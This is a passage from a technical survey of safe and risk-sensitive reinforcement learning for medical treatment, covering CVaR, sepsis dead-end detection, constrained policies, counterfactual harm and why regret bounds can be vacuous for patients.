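For treatment A this gives 10 + 5 × 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 5. A has the better mean, but B has a far better CVaR, so a cautious doctor might choose B. VaR is less useful because it doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. If B's worst result fell from 30 days to 0, its VaR would still be 40, while its CVaR would drop to 20.

At a level of 100%, CVaR equals the mean, and lower levels are more cautious. B has the higher CVaR at every level up to 60%, and A does from 70% upwards, so the ranking depends on the choice of α. CVaR also ignores everything outside the worst fraction. If A's eight better results all rose to 90 days, its CVaR at 20% would still be 5. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, count this among CVaR's major drawbacks. They use a wider family of measures that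 can give every outcome some weight, but never give a better outcome more weight than a worse one. An equal mix of the mean and CVaR, for example, scores A at 32.5 and B at 45.

### How a network learns a whole distribution

An ordinary Q-network returns one number for each treatment, its estimate of the average outcome. A distributional network returns many numbers, each an estimate of one quantile. (The 10% quantile is the VaR at 10%.) Training minimizes a loss that penalizes errors in the two directions differently. For an estimate q of the quantile at level τ and an observed outcome z, the loss is

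τ · (z − q) if z is above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − z) if z is below q.

To estimate the 10% quantile, training applies a penalty of 0.1 for each day the outcome exceeds the estimate and 0.9 for each day it falls short. The upward and downward pushes from these penalties balance when nine outcomes lie above the estimate for every one below it, so training moves the estimate to that point.

At the last decision, z is the recorded outcome. For earlier decisions, training uses a Bellman equation for whole distributions, in which Z(s,a) has the same distribution as r(s,a) + γ · Z(s′,a′). It draws samples from the network's estimate for the next state, discounts them, adds the reward, and uses the results in place of recorded outcomes. Errors in the estimates for later states therefore carry over to earlier ones, as in ordinary Q-learning.

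### Distributional dead-end discovery

Taylor Killian, Sonali Parbhoo and Marzyeh Ghassemi applied this to dead-ends in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the two networks of the original method with distributional ones and added a pessimism penalty. After training, they drew 1,000 values for each treatment, sorted them and averaged the lowest fraction α. These averages replace the ordinary values in the original flagging rule.

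They used 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, and hourly decisions instead of 4-hour ones. The test group had 1,237 patients, including 167 who died. The new method warned about 10 hours earlier on average than the original. To find out which change helped, the team also tried each one alone and measured the AUC, the same quantity as the AUROC:

| | Networks that learn averages | Networks that learn distributions |
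|---|---|---|
| No pessimism penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Pessimism penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Either change alone brings most of the improvement, and combining them adds little more. The figures for the distributional networks may slightly overstate their performance. According to the table's caption, they are averages over all levels of α, but according to the appendix they are the best result at any level.

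The earlier warnings came with many more false alarms. With fixed thresholds, these are the shares of test patients whose condition the two methods flagged at least once (the last column follows from the other two):

| | Patients who died | Survivors | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| New method, α = 100% | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| New method, α = 50% | 77% | 34% | 26% |
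| New method, α = 10% | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| New method, α = 5% | 95% | 80% | 16% |

Flagging every patient would be right 13.5% of the time, so at α = 5% the alarm is barely informative. An alarm that goes off for four in five survivors will also go off early for the patients who die. The new method flagged patients earlier than the original did, by about as much for survivors as for those who died, which fits this reading. The AUC is the fairer comparison because it covers all thresholds, and the new method is clearly better on it.

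### What CVaR adds when the outcome is death or survival

Killian and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to modelling worst-case outcomes. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, suggests that CVaR itself contributed little.

In the dead-end problem the outcome is −1 for death and 0 for survival. Let p be the risk of death. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α consists entirely of deaths, and CVaR is −1. If p is smaller than α, deaths make up a share p/α of that fraction and the rest are survivors. Therefore

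CVaR_α = −min(p/α, 1).

If death scores −1 and survival scores 0, a treatment with probability p of death has a mean score of −p. Its CVaR is −p/α, with a minimum of −1. CVaR therefore ranks treatments exactly as the mean does when p is below α, but gives every treatment the same score when p is α or higher. At α = 10%, a treatment that kills 10% of patients and one that kills 90% both score −1.

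With the new method's threshold of −0.5, a flag means that p/α is above 0.5, which is the same as a risk of death above α/2. The recovery network gives the same rule. Lowering α from 100% to 5% therefore has the same effect as keeping the ordinary average and lowering the alarm threshold from a 50% risk of death to 2.5%. The lower threshold explains the pattern in the table of flags without any appeal to worst cases.

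Stretching the scale cannot change the AUC, and scoring a 10% risk the same as a 90% risk discards information. The improvement in AUC must therefore come largely from how the networks learn. The derivation is exact only for an outcome with exactly two possible values. A trained network's quantiles change smoothly from one level to the next, so its CVaR can differ from the formula and might partly reflect the network's own uncertainty.

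Two of the team's results support the derivation. At α = 100%, where CVaR is the mean, the new networks used a threshold of 50% and flagged 58% of the patients who died. The original network flagged 41%, even with a much looser threshold of 15%, so the two must have learned very different averages. Trained on only a tenth of the data, the new networks still reached an AUC of 0.685, higher than the original method's AUC with all the data.

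The team chose a penalty weight of 0.035 through a search. Higher weights make the new method more pessimistic, and above 0.2 it did worse than the original at every α.

CVaR also makes the caps on dangerous treatments much stricter, because each cap becomes 1 + CVaR_α. At α = 10%, the cap is 0 for any treatment with a risk of death of 10% or more. No policy could then satisfy the caps for the earlier patient whose three treatments carried risks of 10%, 28% and 82%.

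### Worst outcomes over a course of treatment

CVaR can change the ranking of treatments when the outcome has more than two possible values, such as the number of days at home. With several decisions, the result depends on when the program applies CVaR. Moghimi and Ku warn that a program can use CVaR at every decision and still do badly on the CVaR of the whole course of treatment.

Suppose a slow-acting treatment gives a patient a 10% chance of getting worse, and 10% of the patients who get worse die, so the total risk of death is 1%. A fast-acting treatment kills 5% of patients at once and cures the rest. If death scores −1 and survival 0, the CVaR of the whole course at α = 10% is −0.1 for the slow treatment and −0.5 for the fast one. If the program instead applies CVaR at each step, it gives the worsened state a value of −1, because the 10% of patients who die after getting worse make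 up the entire worst tenth. The slow treatment has a 10% chance of leading to that state, so its value is also −1. The program would therefore choose the fast treatment, which kills five times as many patients. Killian and colleagues avoid this problem by computing CVaR once, on the final outcome.

Many programs choose the action with the best CVaR over the remaining outcomes at each decision, which can also be a mistake. If a fifth of patients deteriorate and all the worst results occur among them, the worst 10% of all patients are the worst half of that group. Once a patient has deteriorated, a policy for the whole course of treatment should therefore consider the worst half of that patient's possible outcomes. A program that still uses the worst tenth is too cautious.

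Moghimi and Ku note that a policy that optimizes CVaR over the whole course of treatment becomes more cautious after a favourable run of events. Two patients in the same condition could therefore get different advice because one had been luckier earlier, which would be hard to justify in clinical practice.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process separates what a policy should achieve from what it must avoid. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, such as 1 for every decision at which blood pressure is dangerously low. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

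maximize E[ total reward ] subject to E[ total cost ] ≤ κ,

where κ is the limit. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. This has an advantage over a single combined reward, since doctors may find it easier to agree on a maximum rate of dangerous events than on how many points each one is worth.

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied such limits to sepsis. They argue that a reward based on an organ-failure score pushes patients towards normal values but can't guarantee that every state on the way is safe. Their policy has to meet one limit for each safety measure and another on how often it leads to states and treatments outside the records. They estimated that mortality would be 78% lower than under the clinicians, an implausibly large reduction for a change in fluid and vasopressor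 doses.

The limits apply to an average over patients. Suppose the cost is 1 if a patient suffers a dangerous event and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.05. Two policies for 100 patients can both meet it exactly:

| | Risk for 95 patients | Risk for the other 5 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Policy 2 | 1% | 81% | 5% |

If the second policy earns slightly more reward, the program will choose it. The program maximizes reward by concentrating the allowed risk on whichever patients yield the most reward per unit of risk. These could be the same kind of patient every time, for example those with failing kidneys.

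A limit on the CVaR of the cost would not prevent this. Both policies lead to five dangerous events per 100 patients, so the overall distribution of outcomes is the same, and so is every measure computed from it. Distinguishing the policies requires estimating each patient's own risk and then looking at the patients with the highest risks. Among the 5% of patients at highest risk, the average risk is 5% under the first policy and 81% under the second.

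Another option is to apply the limit to each state separately. That protects the five patients, but the limit may be impossible to meet for the sickest patients, whose risk exceeds 5% whatever the doctors do. For them, the limit would have to be set relative to the lowest achievable risk, and estimates of that risk are uncertain.

An average can also hide how danger is spread over time. If patients are in danger at an average of 0.05 decisions each, at most 5% of them are ever in danger, because each of those patients is in danger at one or more decisions. Yan and colleagues use a similar argument to turn their limit on leaving the records into a probability for the whole course of treatment. With a looser limit, averaging one decision in danger per patient, the argument can't rule out that every patient is in danger at some point.

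Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, limit this probability directly. They require at least a 1 − α probability that a patient stays within safe bounds throughout treatment, including between decisions. The program also chooses when to reassess the patient, up to eight times. In a simulator built from sepsis records, the safety bound was a lactate level of 8.5 mmol/L (high lactate is a sign that tissues lack oxygen). With one constrained learning algorithm, all 500 simulated treatment courses were safe when the program chose the times, compared with 0.6% when the times were evenly spaced.

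Two algorithms without a safety constraint kept only 26% and 3% of courses safe even when they could choose the times, so choosing the times was not enough on its own. But the main simulator represents a single patient, so the probability of safety covers random variation in that patient's course. In a mixed population, a 95% probability of safety could still mean that 95 of every 100 patients are always safe and the other five never are.

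### Sedation in intensive care

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used 47,144 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV to study what happens when the reward leaves out the worst outcome. They trained two policies to recommend hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. One was trained only to reduce reported pain, while the other was also penalized for deaths up to 30 days after discharge.

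The researchers kept both policies close to what doctors had done, and on average both recommended doses close to the recorded ones. They scored how closely each patient's actual doses matched each policy. Patients whose treatment resembled the pain-only policy had less pain but died slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.119 between agreement and mortality. Agreement with the policy that also counted deaths was associated with lower mortality, with a correlation of −0.316, and with even less pain.

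The policies differed most for patients with several chronic illnesses. As the number and severity of these illnesses rose, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol than the doctors had given, and the other policy did the reverse. Neither policy's inputs included diagnoses, so both must have responded to signs of frailty in measurements such as vital signs and laboratory values.

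This is good evidence that leaving death out of the reward changes the advice in a worrying direction, but much weaker evidence that following the second policy would save lives. A policy trained to avoid death will tend to recommend the doses that survivors received, and survivors may have received them because they were less ill. The pain results have a similar problem, because propofol sedates without relieving pain, and a deeply sedated patient may report less pain without having less of it. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and observational, and list confounding among the limitations.

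The penalty for death is also traded against other outcomes, with no limit on how many deaths the policy may accept. The researchers set it at ten times the penalty for maximum pain throughout the stay, reasoning that one death would then outweigh any possible relief of pain. But a policy chooses between risks, and with this penalty it would accept up to a 10-percentage-point increase in the risk of death to spare a patient a whole stay of maximum pain.

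The program also discounts future rewards by 1% an hour, which further reduces the weight of death relative to pain. Seen from the first hour of a ten-day stay, a death at the end counts as about 0.9 instead of 10, and constant maximum pain counts as 0.38 instead of 1. Relieving that pain would then be worth a 42-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. Few doctors would knowingly accept this trade, and setting an explicit limit on mortality would have required someone to state how much added risk was acceptable.

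### When a treatment that is better on average does harm

Even a policy with low average costs can leave individual patients worse off than they would have been. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a patient harmed if the outcome under the chosen treatment is strictly worse than it would have been under a reference treatment. Let Y(a) be a patient's outcome under treatment a and Y(a′) the same patient's outcome under the reference. The harm rate in state x is

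HR(x; a, a′) = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) given x ).

In their example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30 points, but at each decision it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time gives 29 points and reduces the number of harmful decisions from four to two. A program that maximizes only the total would still choose surgery both times.

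The example works because it shows both outcomes for every patient. In reality doctors see only one of them. Suppose that 80% of patients survive with a treatment and 75% without it. It may be that the treatment saves 5% and kills nobody, but many other combinations produce the same two survival rates:

| | Least harm | Unrelated outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 75% | 60% | 55% |
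| Survive only with treatment | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Survive only without treatment | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| Die either way | 20% | 5% | 0% |

In every column, the first two rows add up to 80% and the first and third add up to 75%. The share of patients harmed can therefore be anything from 0 to 20%. It can't be higher, because only 20% of patients die with the treatment. A larger trial wouldn't narrow this range, since even an infinitely large one would yield only the 80% and the 75%.

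### Narrowing the range

Recorded differences between patients can narrow the range considerably. Suppose three quarters of patients are mildly ill, and 98% of them survive with treatment and 95% without. The other quarter are severely ill, and 26% of them survive with treatment and 15% without. The overall survival rates are still 80% and 75%. But treatment can harm at most 2% of the mildly ill, because only 2% of them die with it, and at most 15% of the severely ill, because only 15% would survive without it. The maximum share of all patients harmed drops from 20% to about 5%. A randomized trial can provide these figures if it has enough patients in each group.

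Getting from a range to a single number takes an assumption about how the two outcomes go together in the same patient:

| Assumption | Share harmed | Can data check it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–20% | |
| Survival rates known for mild and severe illness | 0–5% | Yes |
| The treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it | 0% | Data can refute it but never confirm it |
| The two outcomes are unrelated among all patients | 15% | Data can refute it but never confirm it |

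If any group of patients had lower survival with treatment, that would disprove the claim that treatment never kills anyone. The mild and severe groups already disprove the claim that the outcomes are unrelated, because 15% lies outside the narrower range. An assumption may still be false even if the data don't contradict it.

If the survival rates come from patient records, there must also be no unrecorded confounding. Li and colleagues make this assumption and acknowledge that observed data can't verify it. Randomization would make the assumption hold, but it still wouldn't reveal how the two outcomes are jointly distributed.

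For that they use a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. With normally distributed outcomes, it needs only one more number, the correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments. The harm rate is then

HR = Φ( (m′ − m) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) ),

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the treatment, m′ and σ′ are those under the reference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a treatment that gives 60 days at home on average, compared with 55 for the reference, both with a standard deviation of 20:

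| Correlation ρ | Patients harmed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 45% |
| 0 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 4% |
| 1 | 0% |

The same records fit every row of the table equally well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot identify ρ and recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range. That is sound advice, but the table shows that the results can depend heavily on whether ρ is 0.9 or 0.99, and it is hard to imagine what clinical knowledge could distinguish between those values.

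### Whether harm should count separately

To make a policy avoid harm, Li and colleagues subtract a penalty, β times the harm rate (HR), from the outcome. With survival worth 1 and death 0, the treatment in the example scores 0.80 − β · HR and the reference scores 0.75. If β is 1, the program recommends the treatment only when it harms fewer than 5% of patients. If it actually harms 20%, the program withholds it, and five more patients per hundred die than if all had been treated. The decision depends on the harm rate, which no trial can determine.

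There is an argument for accepting lower average survival to harm fewer patients. Doctors have long held that they should first do no harm, and many people judge a death caused by a treatment more severely than one caused by the disease. This argument is strongest when an aggressive treatment like surgery is compared with a milder reference treatment. But a patient who must choose without knowing how the treatment would affect them has an 80% chance of surviving with it and a 75% chance without it. Nearly everyone would choose the treatment, whatever share of patients it harms. If doctors could identify in advance the patients whom the treatment would kill, an ordinary policy that used this information would already avoid treating them, because their survival would be lower with treatment.

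The penalty also depends on the choice of reference. The reference counts as harmless by definition, even if patients die for lack of treatment, so a large β pushes the program towards it.

### Learning a policy that avoids harm

The method first estimates the means and standard deviations from the records, computes a harm rate for each recorded decision and subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome. It then runs fitted Q-iteration on the adjusted outcomes, repeatedly fitting a regression to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Since only the rewards change, the penalty can be combined with most other offline methods.

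Harm at each decision refers only to the immediate outcome, so an operation that makes a patient worse this month and better next year counts as harmful. In the sepsis task, where the reward is 0 until the end of the stay, no earlier treatment could count as harmful.

In a simulation with 1,000 patients and 20 decisions each, a small penalty (β = 0.1) reduced average harm from 0.126 to 0.070 and lowered the outcome only from 2.304 to 2.264. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 left harm at 0.043 but reduced the outcome from 1.71 to 0.98, well below the 1.55 achieved by choosing treatments at random. Li and colleagues set ρ to 1 and gave both treatments the same random variation, so the treatment harmed exactly those patients whose recorded state was above zero. Individual harm could therefore be determined from the recorded state, which removed the hard part of the problem.

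They also tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly records over five years and four possible drug combinations:

| | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| β = 3, ρ = 0 | 5.32 | 0.122 |
| β = 7, ρ = 0 | 5.10 | 0.065 |
| β = 7, ρ = 1 | 5.07 | 0.077 |
| Recorded treatment | 3.35 | 0.383 |
| Random treatment | 3.36 | 0.339 |

The penalty cut estimated harm by more than half but worsened the outcome by 12%. The results changed little with ρ, but the researchers seem to have varied ρ only when training the policies. The policy without a penalty has a harm rate of exactly 0.268 at every value of ρ, even though the formula for the harm rate contains ρ. The results therefore may not show how much the harm estimates themselves depend on ρ.

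The comparison with recorded treatment is not a fair test of clinicians either, because Li and colleagues represented past practice by how often each drug combination occurred overall, regardless of the patient's condition. Unsurprisingly, this baseline did about as well as random choice.

### The guarantees on outcome and harm

Li and colleagues prove a bound on what they call regret, which is the suboptimality gap in the terms used here. With high probability, the gap is at most

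4ε√d / (λ₀(1 − γ)²) + 2CdMκ·log(n) / (λ₀(1 − γ)³√n) + 2γᴷ(M + β) / (1 − γ)².

The first term comes from errors in the estimated harm rate, where ε is the largest error and d is the number of features that describe a state and treatment. The second comes from having only n recorded decisions, with outcomes no larger than M. Here C is a constant, and κ sets how high the probability is, rather than a cost limit as before. The last term shrinks quickly as the number of iterations K grows. The quantity λ₀ measures how well the records cover all combinations of features, and poor coverage makes the bound larger.

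A second theorem limits the difference in harm between the learned policy and the best policy for the chosen β. This is weaker than a limit on harm, because the best policy may harm many patients. The theorem also requires that near-ties between the two best treatments be rare. Set-valued policies are designed for such near-ties, which Tang and colleagues found in half of the sepsis states.

Both theorems assume that the estimated harm rate approaches the true rate as records accumulate. If ρ is wrong, the estimate approaches a wrong value, and ε does not shrink to zero, however many patients there are.

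Even with the right ρ, the bound is loose. Suppose γ = 0.9, as in the experiments, with ten features scaled to at most 1, the best possible coverage (λ₀ = 1), β = 1 and outcomes between −1 and 1. If the estimated harm rate is off by three percentage points, the first term alone allows a gap of 38 points, although no two policies in this problem can differ by more than 30.

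## How a near-optimal regret guarantee can say nothing

A guarantee is vacuous if it is true but rules nothing out, as with the loose bound of Li and colleagues. A guarantee is also uninformative when its conditions do not hold. The best regret bounds in reinforcement learning are near-optimal, but they have both problems when applied to patients.

### What "near-optimal" means

Suppose a program treats K patients one after another and may change its policy after each. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define its regret as

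Regret(K) = sum over k = 1, …, K of [ V⋆(sₖ) − V^πₖ(sₖ) ],

where sₖ is the state in which patient k arrives and πₖ is the policy the program uses for that patient. They proved a bound on this sum for an algorithm called upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), which learns by being optimistic:

1. For every treatment it has already given in a state, estimate from the counts how likely each next state is.
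2. Compute the values backwards from the last decision, but add a bonus to each treatment. The fewer patients have received the treatment in that state, the larger the bonus.
3. Give every untried treatment the highest possible value.
4. Treat the next patient with the highest-valued treatment in each state, add the results to the counts and start again.

With high probability, the regret is then at most about

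√(HSAT) + H²S²A + H√T,

where H is the number of decisions per patient, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T = KH the total number of decisions. "About" hides constants and logarithms. The reward for each decision must lie between 0 and 1.

The bound is near-optimal because it nearly matches a lower bound. For any algorithm, regret reaches about √(HSAT) on some problem of the same size. This minimax comparison ranks algorithms by their performance on the hardest problem, so an algorithm can be near-optimal and still lose almost all the achievable reward, if every other algorithm would too. Quadrupling the number of patients doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per patient, but that average may start out very high.

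### Applying the bound to sepsis

Tang and colleagues had 20,940 patients, 750 states, 25 actions and up to 18 decisions per patient. If a program had treated these patients itself, T would be 376,920, and the leading term would be

√(18 × 750 × 25 × 376,920) ≈ 356,700.

At one point per decision, the largest possible regret is 376,920, so the bound would rule out only the worst 5% of the range.

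Even this is too generous, because the sepsis task gives a reward only at the end. If survival earns 1 and death 0, regret is the expected number of deaths that the best policy would have prevented. It cannot exceed 20,940, the number of patients, so a bound of 356,700 rules nothing out. The clinicians in the records lost 2,883 patients, so their regret was at most about 2,883. The program would have to treat about 320 million patients before the bound's leading term, averaged per patient, fell below the clinicians' death rate.

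The other terms make the bound much larger. The leading term dominates only if T is at least H³S³A, which here is about 61 trillion decisions, or 3.4 trillion patients. Below that, the H²S²A term is larger, at 4.6 billion. With the constants and logarithms that Azar and colleagues state, and a 5% chance of failure, the full bound is about 10¹⁶. The bound also assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every decision. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that if they can differ, for example between the first hours and the third day, the leading term grows by a factor of √H, which here brings it to 1.5 million.

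The theorem is still an advance on earlier work. Its leading term is 116 times smaller than the best earlier bound, HS√(AT), which would be 41 million with the same numbers.

The constants also determine how the algorithm treats patients. In the simpler of its two versions, the bonus exceeds the highest possible value until about 36,500 patients have received the same treatment in the same state. An average state would see about 500 decisions in the whole study, so all 25 doses would keep the highest possible value throughout, and the algorithm would choose among them arbitrarily. A smaller bonus would give more sensible doses, but the proof would no longer apply.

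### Better bounds and easier problems

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed the requirement for trillions of decisions. Up to logarithms, their algorithm has a regret of at most

min{ √(SAH³K), HK },

for any number of patients, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor and logarithms on the hardest problems. But HK is simply the most that anyone could lose. The square root is the smaller of the two only when K exceeds SAH, which is 337,500 patients in the sepsis task. For 20,940 patients, the optimal guarantee is that the program will lose no more than everything. Limiting the average loss to 5% of the maximum would take 135 million patients, again ignoring logarithms.

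Using fewer states would reduce the number of patients needed, but not by enough. With the 100 clusters that Gottesman and colleagues tried, the bound would still need more than 45,000 patients to be informative, and each state would describe the patient less well.

A better objection is that sepsis may be much easier than the hardest problem of its size. As Zhang and colleagues point out, algorithms often do far better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest. A vacuous bound is therefore no evidence that an algorithm is bad. They also proved bounds that shrink on easier problems. One of them is

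min{ √(SAH²K·v⋆), K·v⋆ },

where v⋆ is the average value of the best policy. If only survival earns a reward, K·v⋆ is the number of patients the best policy would save. The square root is smaller only when that number exceeds SAH², or about 6.1 million. Below that, the guarantee is that the program will not lose more patients than the best policy would have saved. Another version shrinks when outcomes are almost predictable, but it includes an extra term of SAH², which they show to be unavoidable.

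### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Many regret bounds for tasks that never restart depend on the diameter D. This is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that takes longest. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) quotes a regret bound of about DS√(AT) for an algorithm by Jaksch and colleagues. If recovering from kidney failure takes 1,000 steps on average, D is at least 1,000. If death is one of the states, D and the bound are both infinite, because no policy can get from death to any other state.

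*REGAL* (2012) replaces the diameter D with a smaller quantity and extends the result to problems with states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The extended result still does not cover traps that only bad policies enter.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies what a program can achieve when D may be infinite. In its example, a better state gives twice the long-run reward, but the program may have either a tiny chance ε of reaching it at each attempt or no chance at all. No number of failed attempts can show which is true, so the program can never safely stop trying. As a result, no efficient algorithm without prior knowledge can keep its regret to slow, logarithmic growth in such problems.

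Azar and colleagues avoid the infinite diameter by restarting the task after H steps. In a hospital, each new patient would be a restart, which is realistic because the next patient's condition does not depend on what happened to the last one. But the bound is finite only because it counts each death as a limited loss, which later successes can outweigh.

Early patients also bear more of the regret than later ones. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of patients, the first 1% bear a tenth of it and the first quarter bear half. Researchers call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per patient goes to zero, but the total number of avoidable deaths can still grow without limit.

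### Heaven or Hell

A better algorithm cannot remove the problem of irreversible mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show this with an example they call "Heaven or Hell". A program has two actions, one that leads to a high reward at every later step and one that leads to a low reward, and nothing indicates which is which.

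Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 and the program picks the first action with probability p. If the first action leads to Heaven, the program's expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)(T − 1). If the second does, it is p(T − 1). The larger of these is at least (T − 1)/2, so no choice of p guarantees an average regret much below one half. More time doesn't help because only the program's first choice affects its rewards.

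With restarts, the program would learn the answer from its first patient and use it for everyone else, but this works only if later patients react as the first one did. If every patient reacts differently and the recorded data don't explain why, each patient is a new Heaven-or-Hell problem.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an untested sequence of actions might always turn out better. Assuming the agent cannot keep its reward near the maximum forever, they prove that every event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no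 longer destroy itself.

The result applies to agents that rule out no actions in advance. Hospital software could rule out many, such as any dose above the known lethal one. This supports the same point, because the knowledge that makes exploration safe has to come from a source other than exploration.

### Counting from the state already reached

Under some definitions of success, irreversible mistakes don't count against an agent. Cohen and colleagues discuss a standard definition under which an agent is optimal in the long run if its value approaches the best value achievable from its current position. An agent caught in a trap counts as optimal because the best value it can still achieve is as bad as its own.

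A related kind of regret compares the program with a reference policy in the states that the program has reached. Suppose the program's first dose puts a sepsis patient in a dead-end, while the reference policy would have saved the patient:

| | Program's reward | Reference policy's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start from the patient's arrival | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions 1–17, in the states the program reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |
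| Decision 18, in the state the program reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the second method, the program made no mistake, because the fatal dose earned at least as much immediate reward as the right one, and no treatment could have made a difference afterwards.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proves that a player can have zero regret and still lose heavily. In its example, a player repeatedly chooses among several actions, one of which is ruinous if chosen first. No action loses anything in the first round. If the player's first choice was the ruinous action, every action then loses 1 point in each later round. Otherwise, no action loses anything. All actions lose the same amount in any given round, so the player's regret by the usual definition is zero. But if the player chooses the ruinous action first with probability p, the expected loss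 over T rounds is about pT, while sticking to any other action from the start would have lost nothing. If one of 25 doses were ruinous and the first dose were chosen at random, p would be 4%.

Policy regret, proposed as an alternative to ordinary regret, compares the learner's loss with what the best fixed choice would have lost from the beginning, including all its consequences. No algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret goes to zero if one early action can affect every later round. If the effects of an action fade after a fixed number of rounds, an algorithm can repeat each action long enough to see its lasting effect. Over T rounds, this turns an ordinary regret bound of order √T into a policy regret bound of order T^(2/3). The assumption that effects fade would suit a drug that leaves the body within a day. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*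 (2026) uses policy regret for opponents who react to a learner's recent policies, and calls ordinary regret inadequate in that setting.

The definition Azar and colleagues use avoids this flaw because it starts from the patient's arrival and counts a fatal first dose in full.

### Records in place of experiments

The proof for UCBVI works only if the program chooses the treatments itself. Because of the bonuses, its estimated values are very likely to be at least as high as the true best ones. The loss on a patient is then at most the amount by which the program overestimated its own policy, which is roughly the sum of the bonuses for the treatments that the patient received. After N uses, a treatment's bonus is proportional to 1/√N, and

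1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N.

The total is largest, at most 2√(SAT), when the T decisions are spread evenly over the SA combinations of state and treatment. Values range up to H, so the regret is at most about H√(SAT), the leading term of the bound for the simpler version of the algorithm. The proof works because each mistake adds a case to the count whose small size caused it, so the program can't repeat the mistake for long.

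Clinicians chose the treatments in patient records. If they never gave a certain dose in a certain state, its count stays at 0 however many years of similar records the hospital adds. UCBVI would give this dose the highest possible value and recommend it. Learning from fixed records therefore calls for pessimism instead of the optimism that makes online learning efficient.

A regret bound also implies a guarantee about a single policy. Regret is the sum of the suboptimality gaps of K policies, so a policy picked at random from the K has an expected gap of Regret(K)/K. Zhang and colleagues use a similar argument to show that about SAH³/ε² patients are enough to find a policy with a gap of at most ε.

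Average regret covers only the policies that treated the patients. If the 20,940 patients in the database are treated as the K rounds, those policies are the clinicians' own choices. Dividing the total regret by 20,940 would then give the average amount by which the clinicians fell short of the best policy. A policy that a program fits to the records afterwards treated none of these patients, so it doesn't appear in the sum.

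The Heaven or Hell problem also arises when a method learns only from fixed records. Suppose two hospitals are identical except that a dose no clinician ever gave would cure every patient in one and kill every patient in the other. Their records are identical, so any method would recommend the same dose in both. Guarantees for such methods have to bound the suboptimality gap instead of regret, and they need assumptions about coverage.

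### Exploring within known limits

One reply is that a program can explore safely if it starts with a safe policy. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the policy used for each patient, including the first, to have an expected cost within a budget. Their program is given one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and it departs from this policy only when a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost is within the budget.

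Suppose the cost is 1 for a death and the known policy is the clinicians', under which 13.8% of the patients in the sepsis records died. The budget has to be higher than that, for example 15%, which would permit about 258 more deaths among 20,940 patients. The regret bound is about

H^2.5 · S√(AK) / (budget − cost of the known policy),

or 60 billion. Even with the widest gap that the formula allows, it would be 41 million. The guarantee about reward is therefore vacuous, but the one about safety is not. With high probability, no policy that the program tries will exceed an expected death rate of 15%. With so little data, the program could probably meet this limit only by imitating the clinicians most of the time. As with other limits on expected cost, a few patients may still face a high risk.

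Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, require a safety limit to hold at every step. Their algorithm must be given a safe way through the whole task and the states that can follow each action. They argue that without information about which states can follow, no safe algorithm can bring its average regret to zero. They count an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a violation. This definition works for a maximum dose. But if the violation is death, every treatment for septic shock is unsafe, including the best one, so the algorithm has no safe course of treatment to start from.

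### Asking a mentor

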